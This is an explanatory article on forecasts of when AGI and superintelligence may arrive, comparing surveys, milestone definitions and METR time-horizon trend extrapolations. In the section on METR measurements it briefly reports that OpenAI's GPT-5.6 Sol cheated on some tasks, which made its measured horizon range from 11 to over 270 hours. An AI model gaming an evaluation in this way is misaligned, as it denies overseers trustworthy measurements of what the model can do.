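# When superintelligent AI might arrive, and how society could prepare while AI does routine work

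## What is superintelligence, and what does a timeline measure?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best humans at virtually all tasks people do mainly by thinking. No developer had announced such a system by early December 2026. Company heads, academics and specialist forecasters have published estimates of when one will arrive, ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but some comes from imprecise wording. Two people may give different years because they have different machines in mind, or because one gives the most likely year and the other gives the year by which they see a 50% chance of arrival.

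These estimates are the basis for a practical claim that superintelligence may come soon, so society should prepare for it now, while people go on using today's AI for ordinary tasks. The AI Futures Project makes a short version of this claim in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), saying that it cannot confidently name a year but that people should be ready for an early one. The project is a small forecasting group, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025.

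The idea is decades old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the definition that later writers adapted. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including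 social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He argued for a date in the first third of this century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* focused more on how people could keep control of such a system, and it brought the subject to a wide public.

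### The milestones and their tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known milestone short of superintelligence and the hardest to define. Roughly, it is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but each survey sets its own threshold. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. On his account, both concepts are useful for planning well ahead, but as AI gets close to AGI, people cannot agree whether it has arrived. Ord thinks AI had reached this ambiguous stage by early 2026, when a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already counted as AGI.

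Most of the sharper tests come from two sources. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the term AGI with a sequence of narrower milestones. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, uses two broader milestones.

We can apply all of these to one imaginary AI. It proves famous theorems, but when its owner leaves it in charge of a small office for a year, it loses track of the suppliers by March and has paid the rent twice by June.

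| Milestone | What the AI must do | Does the theorem prover qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Be worth more to a leading AI company's coding than all its human software engineers | Unclear; proofs are weak evidence |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Be a better choice for an AI company than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably not |
| AGI | Match skilled humans at most cognitive work | Depends on the threshold |
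| Top-expert-dominating AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, on strict definitions by a wide margin | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour | Make it possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No |

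*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the coding test as the point when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers might still be better at parts of the job. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls this kind of stage "parity", when removing the AI from a sector would hurt output more than removing the people. An earlier stage, "adequacy", begins when machines can keep a sector running, even poorly, without people. Tractors have multiplied farm output but are nowhere near adequacy, because they still need farmers. The last stage is "supremacy", when human help only gets in the way, as it now does in chess. Cotra thinks that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median estimate of the time remaining by switching definitions.

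A superhuman AI researcher must pass the coding test and also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this rung at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. The theorem prover might fall short here for the same reason it fails in the office, since a research programme also runs for months and goes wrong in ways nobody anticipated. This rung gets particular attention because a system that reaches it could do the research that produces more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the higher rungs might then follow soon after.

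The AI Futures Project adds a thought experiment for top-expert-dominating AI. If the system were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely. An AI that advances number theory but cannot keep an office's accounts accurately would fail this test.

Superintelligence is very close to this milestone, though how close depends on who is using the word. Under the project's strict definition, the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Ordinary usage is looser. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to that autumn's forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) says the word usually means AI that can do roughly everything better than you can, but he also applies it to a system that only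 automates AI research. A prediction of "superintelligence in 2027" can therefore refer to any of three milestones, and the year means little until the reader knows which one is meant.

The two survey milestones don't fit neatly on this ladder because they include physical work. An AI could outperform every expert at desk work and still be physically unable to repair a boiler. The milestones also take cost into account, so a machine that does a job very well at ten times a worker's wage does not count. AI Impacts told respondents to exclude tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The researchers' answers put full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after high-level machine intelligence in 2047. Logically, it should come no later, since machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap shows how much wording can affect experts' forecasts.

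### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. The forecaster divides 100% among the years ahead and, usually, "never". Here is an invented example, made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance the milestone arrives in it | Chance it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 17% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
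| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 5% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 12% | 62% |
| 2036–2045 | 13% | 75% |
| 2046–2065 | 10% | 85% |
| After 2065, or never | 15% | – |

The median is the date by which the running total reaches 50%, here the end of 2031. The quartiles are the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75%, here the ends of 2028 and 2045. Half of the probability lies between the quartiles, but it is spread unevenly, since the lower quartile is three years before the median and the upper one is fourteen years after it. Statisticians call the stretched later side a long right tail. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, even though the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the year will end without the milestone. No later year matches it only because the remaining probability is spread so thinly. An average date would be useless here because the forecast includes some chance that the milestone never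 arrives, which can't be averaged with dates.

Real forecasts have this shape. According to the Forethought essay, in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considered 2028 the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI to arrive, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 90th percentile was after 2050. The tail is long partly because AI progress depends on computing power and skilled staff, and the AI Futures Project expects both to grow more slowly further into the future. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by then, the remaining progress will take longer.

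Some newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. The title of *AI 2027* reflected the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median when it came out was 2028. When the AI Futures Project published new medians at the turn of 2026, several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, compared them with the old mode and so overstated how far the forecasters had pushed back their estimates. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Ord suspects a broader misunderstanding, in which academics may hope readers will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

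Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast describes how fast AI could advance if companies and governments did not deliberately slow it down. To turn it into an unconditional prediction, a reader has to factor in the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

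The condition makes such forecasts awkward to score. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress without stopping it. If 2027 passed without the predicted events, that would count against their forecast if nobody had slowed AI development, but not if governments had taken their advice.

### Built, released and used

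Even with the milestone and the condition fixed, "arrive" can refer to several dates. AI Impacts told its survey respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". For specific tasks, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in under a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI can reach a milestone before anyone has built the system. The next date is when a laboratory has a working system, followed by when customers can use it, and then by its diffusion, or spread into ordinary use in firms and public bodies. Effects on employment or growth figures may appear later still.

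These dates can be years apart. In the thought experiment about remote jobs, the system has to be capable of doing any of the jobs, but it only has to be able to do a tenth of them at one time, using half of the AI computing power in the United States. Most offices could look much the same on the day a system met this standard, because there would not be enough chips to run it in all of them.

The dates also don't have to fall in a fixed order. A company could use a new system for its own AI research months before selling it, so the system would affect AI progress before its release. Mowshowitz separately tracks what he calls the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could also pass before most people had used the system responsible. Ord's preferred threshold is when AI has dramatic effects on civilisation, such as doubling the rate of technological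 progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give dates a decade apart if one uses Ord's threshold and the other dates the system's arrival in the laboratory.

### Routine work

The subject also includes the work AI does before superintelligence arrives. Labour economists usually start from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 divided jobs into tasks and classed the tasks as routine or non-routine. A task was routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly were routine. Writing a legal brief, managing staff and driving a truck through traffic were non-routine, because people can do them but can't state the rules they follow. The division had little to do with prestige, since cleaning a building was also non-routine. It fitted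 an older remark by Good, included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, which gave machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

Language models blurred the line between routine and non-routine work because they learn from vast numbers of examples and don't need anyone to write down the rules. They can draft a brief or summarise a meeting, although no programmer could say exactly how to do either. Vinge had expected automation to move into "higher and higher level jobs", and much of what office workers now give to AI is non-routine by the 2003 definition.

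For present-day AI, routine work has to be defined by whether it can be delegated. It is work, whether clerical, analytical or physical, that someone can specify well enough in advance to hand over and can check when it comes back. Matching invoices to orders, translating a manual and sorting parcels all qualify. Deciding whether a firm should open a second branch does not, because much of the job is working out what a good answer would look like, and checking the decision may take years.

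A task can be routine in this sense and still be hard. The theorem prover's work is in one respect closer to routine than the office manager's, because a famous conjecture has an exact statement and a computer can check a fully formalised proof line by line, while nobody can write down in January everything that a small office will need by December.

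## When do surveyed experts and forecasters expect it?

The broadest panel of experts now forecasting AI expects AGI around mid-century. AI safety specialists expect it in about 2033, and users of a public forecasting site expect it in 2030. Superintelligence comes up mostly in follow-up questions about how soon it would arrive after an earlier milestone.

### An expert panel's answer

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and score predictions, has sent the panel regular questions since mid-2025. About 60 superforecasters, who earned the name by their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and some 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.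 The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The institute is not entirely consistent about this definition, as a footnote to the same post describes the target as beating the top human performance on most non-physical work, which is much harder.

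Panelists forecast the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to about 40% (80% of 50%) and moves the overall median to around 2057. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but 2050 is still several years too early as the experts' overall median.

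The same experts expect AI to have a large effect on society before then. The institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to "technology of the century", the level of electricity. They gave a combined 35% to the two levels above it, which represent changes as large as agriculture or the rise of humans. Yet their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. Either many of them think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or something about the AGI question led them to give later dates.

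The Forecasting Research Institute has not revisited the AGI date since. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its ninth round, on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on possible benefits.

### Safety leaders and an online crowd

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) answered a questionnaire before a meeting of their field. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030, among the 48 respondents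 who gave one.

This target includes physical jobs, which the expert panel's target excludes. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of robots, and one put the delay at one to three years. The safety leaders' target was therefore harder in that respect, but their forecast was still 17 years earlier. The expert panel's dates have to allow time for a product to reach the market and for panelists to agree about it. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered, though, because people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to make a career of AI safety.

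Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has the longest-running series. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). To count, a single system has to pass four tests. One is a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to expose the machine, according to a copy of the question with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market. Another requires a robot that can do a task such as assembling a model car from the instructions.

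In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. The robotics test could push the forecast date well past the point where AI can do most remote jobs. The definition also doesn't require long projects or original science, so a system could pass all four tests without being able to do either.

In October 2025 the Metaculus median was October 2033. In February 2026 it was still 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029. Later in 2026 it had moved up to November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The latest median, from after 10 November 2026, is 15 April 2030. The site's median for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, stayed around September 2027 throughout.

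### The largest survey, from 2023

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It had looked for everyone who published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and it reached 18,459 working email addresses. It offered $50 for taking part, and 15% replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person contacted.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which appeared in a journal only in October 2025, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 survey and a smaller one in 2022, before the 2023 survey brought it forward to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Between those surveys, the 50% date for full automation of labour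 moved from 2164 to 2116.

The press still reports these figures as what AI researchers think, but they are three years old. In July 2025 Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon" (reply to AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but the AI Impacts blog had announced none by January 2026.

### From AGI to superintelligence

AI Impacts asked 282 of its respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and then to estimate the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Respondents could count a machine as vastly better if it was only vastly cheaper, so they may have thought vastly more capable machines were even less likely within two years.

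Another 299 respondents judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, defined in the survey as a more than tenfold speed-up of technological progress in under five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 47% thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest thought the chances were about even.

Metaculus users expect a much faster transition. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence would arrive. The median was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in a later 2026 count, with quartiles of about eight months and almost ten years. Weakly general AI is a much lower starting point than high-level machine intelligence, so the transition from there should take longer, if anything. The two groups disagree about how AI progress works once machines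 can do the research.

Adding Metaculus's median gap of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence to its median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, doesn't give a median date for superintelligence. The sum is January 2030, but the median for general AI was then November 2030, and a superintelligent system ought to be able to pass the general AI tests. The two questions also drew different numbers of forecasters. Only 357 people had answered the one about the gap, against about 1,800 for weakly general AI, and they may be a keener group.

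One survey, taken around the turn of 2025, did ask directly about something close to superintelligence. Its 413 respondents estimated when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median answer of 2030. That report calls such AI "high-level machine intelligence", but its definition, unlike the AI Impacts version, leaves out physical work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who thinks such AI might have horrible consequences. People like this are common in the AI safety community, so the 2030 date is best read alongside the safety leaders' answers.

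### Why the dates differ

The choice of respondents matters most, and it can bias a survey in more than one way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists about their field. 80,000 Hours suspects the same of Metaculus users, who seem unusually interested in AI. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

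Skilled forecasters also disagree. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. A year later, a team called Samotsvety, who had studied AI far more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT in between must explain part of the difference. But the first group had also made predictions about the growth of computing power that soon proved wrong, so knowing the subject probably helped. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the expert panel were slightly ahead of the experts.

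Wording can shift a date by decades, as the 69-year gap between the AI Impacts dates for tasks and occupations showed. One group of 1,714 people answered about tasks, and a separate group of 774 answered about occupations. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the survey introduced the question differently to each group. People asked about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. With that job in mind, they may have given a date for it instead of for all occupations. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

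Later papers can also mix up the surveys' definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the 2047 milestone as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from a survey from 2012 and 2013, and is much easier to meet than the one used for the 2047 forecast. A reader who relied on this description would think AI researchers were far more sceptical than they were.

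The form of the question affects the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and asked the other half for the chance that it would arrive by given years. The first group put it 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. That difference comes only from the form of the question, but it is as large as the one between the expert panel and the safety leaders. The well-known estimate of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

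The researchers made the blend by fitting a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the date at which the average reached 50%. Averaging gives a lot of weight to confident people. Suppose five respondents put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% and 95%. The mean is 44%, which makes the group seem almost evenly balanced, even though the middle answer is 20%.

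AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a December 2024 reanalysis, uses the median instead. It also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, because journalists had mostly quoted the earlier date. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that passed exactly through each person's answers made little difference, far less than changing what was combined and how it was averaged.

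No method of pooling forecasts can remove the disagreement among experts. For 2048, the middle half of researchers in the reanalysis gave chances from 1% to 60%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on that panel's early rounds, attributes about half of the spread in its pooled forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts.

### Predicting the panel

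The white paper also started a dispute about what the panel's numbers mean. In the first round, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

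Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous titotal, adds that even the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" differs from the chance of rapid progress. For example, a forecaster might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The forecaster's chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% plus 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too.

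By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that nobody can score objectively whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030 and see who predicted them. The institute also said that its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest. titotal would also have asked experts for the probability that progress will be "rapid", which seems right, since most readers want to know that.

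Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" description was extravagant and might have pulled answers towards faster progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The objection now looks weak for software, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished jobs of that length. It is more reasonable for the household robots that unload dishwashers, which the description also included.

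The panel's 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree. But it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. As Ord's cloud comparison suggests, experts might argue for years after a system had met the definition. If panelists allowed for that delay, they expect the technology itself before 2050, but they expect it later if they thought their colleagues would be easily impressed. Readers can't tell from the published numbers which assumption panelists made.

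### What the respondents had seen

The expert surveys all predate the autumn 2026 results and the evidence from those months that AI was speeding up AI research. Metaculus's latest median for AGI is the only one that certainly came afterward. It is not an independent check on other forecasts, because Metaculus users list the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the question's key factors.

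The expert panel's forecasts were already becoming outdated while the survey round was open. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

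AI advanced faster still in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Panelists might well give an earlier date for AGI today than they did in April, though proofs are weak evidence about whether AI can do the other work in the panel's definition.

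| Source | When people answered | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November or December 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | April 2030 |
| Metaculus | 2026, after mid-May | Superintelligence, counted from weakly general AI | 28 months later |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
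| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, on the same condition |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, 413 forecasters | Around the turn of 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
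| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

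## How do forecasters get a date from trends in AI progress?

A forecaster picks a measure of what AI can do, works out how fast it is rising, decides what score would count as reaching the milestone, and calculates when the trend would reach that score. Unlike most survey answers, the resulting date comes with a calculation that other people can check and change.

The best-known early attempt was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. But nobody could test the comparison with the brain, and many forecasters now start from what AI systems have done. Their usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from the evaluator METR, where Cotra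 now works.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, paying them extra for speed or success. They set each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. They then gave the same tasks to AI models.

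Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted when OpenAI's GPT-5 came out, cites METR figures that put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 about a one in four chance of success on an eight-hour task.

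The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An AI with a five-hour horizon might do a five-hour task in minutes, but it couldn't necessarily replace someone for an afternoon. The 80% figure matters more when mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to almost an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days. But the doubling time was only 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Two forecasters using the same data may therefore choose different doubling times, such as seven months and four, because they start their trend lines in different years.

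By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model failed so few long tasks that METR could hardly tell at what task length its success rate should drop.

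In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11.3 hours counting those runs as failures, 71 hours excluding them, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the latest measurements, which use a new set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR can measure longer tasks than before but still hasn't solved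 the problem of how to time a person on a task that takes weeks.

### From a horizon to a date

In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI can take over a company's coding once it can do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow to 645 times its starting length, which takes about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until June 2029. At seven months per doubling, it takes 65 months, until October 2031.

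The table shows the same calculation for other requirements. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Task length needed at 80% success | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each | Four months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.7 | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
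| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 | August 2028 |
| Forty working years (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | March 2031 | November 2034 | December 2028 |

The requirement is a guess, but even a large error in it changes the forecast date fairly little. Tripling it from one year to three adds about six months if the doubling time is four months. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds more than two years.

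Errors in the measured horizon also have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true horizon would have been growing faster than the chart suggests.

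A different problem could make the trend look too fast. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to how hard it was for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so a trend line that includes those years may exaggerate the improvement. METR's assumption holds up well above 30 minutes, which makes the more recent growth harder to dismiss.

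### Will the doublings get faster?

In the table's last column, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so even an endless series of doublings takes only 40 months in total. The horizon would pass every finite length by September 2029, so the required length would hardly affect the forecast date. Forecasters call growth like this superexponential.

Cotra suggests that AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, because most long tasks can be divided into shorter ones. Several people can't split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long project can be divided into parts, and a project that takes many people many months may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, some agents could plan the project while others carry out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't work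 completely, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

The doublings could also slow down. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. When reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget, companies could multiply their spending on it every few months, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large part. If each doubling in the worked example took four months during the first year and seven months from then on, the one-year requirement would move from June 2029 to January 2031.

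*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested whether the speed-up was real. It used METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, WeirdML, which is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test.

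Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so acceleration would have been hard to detect.

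This is good evidence that progress in coding and mathematics sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence that it is still speeding up. Several accelerating curves predicted each measure almost as well as the two straight lines, and Epoch could not choose between them. In the worked example, assuming continuing acceleration instead of a single change of pace shifts the forecast date by a year for the one-year requirement and by more than two years for the longest one.

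### The AI Futures Model

AI now does part of the work that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to include this feedback, which the simple calculation leaves out.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, a company that keeps using the full amount has doubled its effective compute. Effective compute grows through buying more chips and through research, which depends on people, experiments and help from AI. As it grows, AI can do more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. At some level of effective compute, the AI becomes an automated coder.

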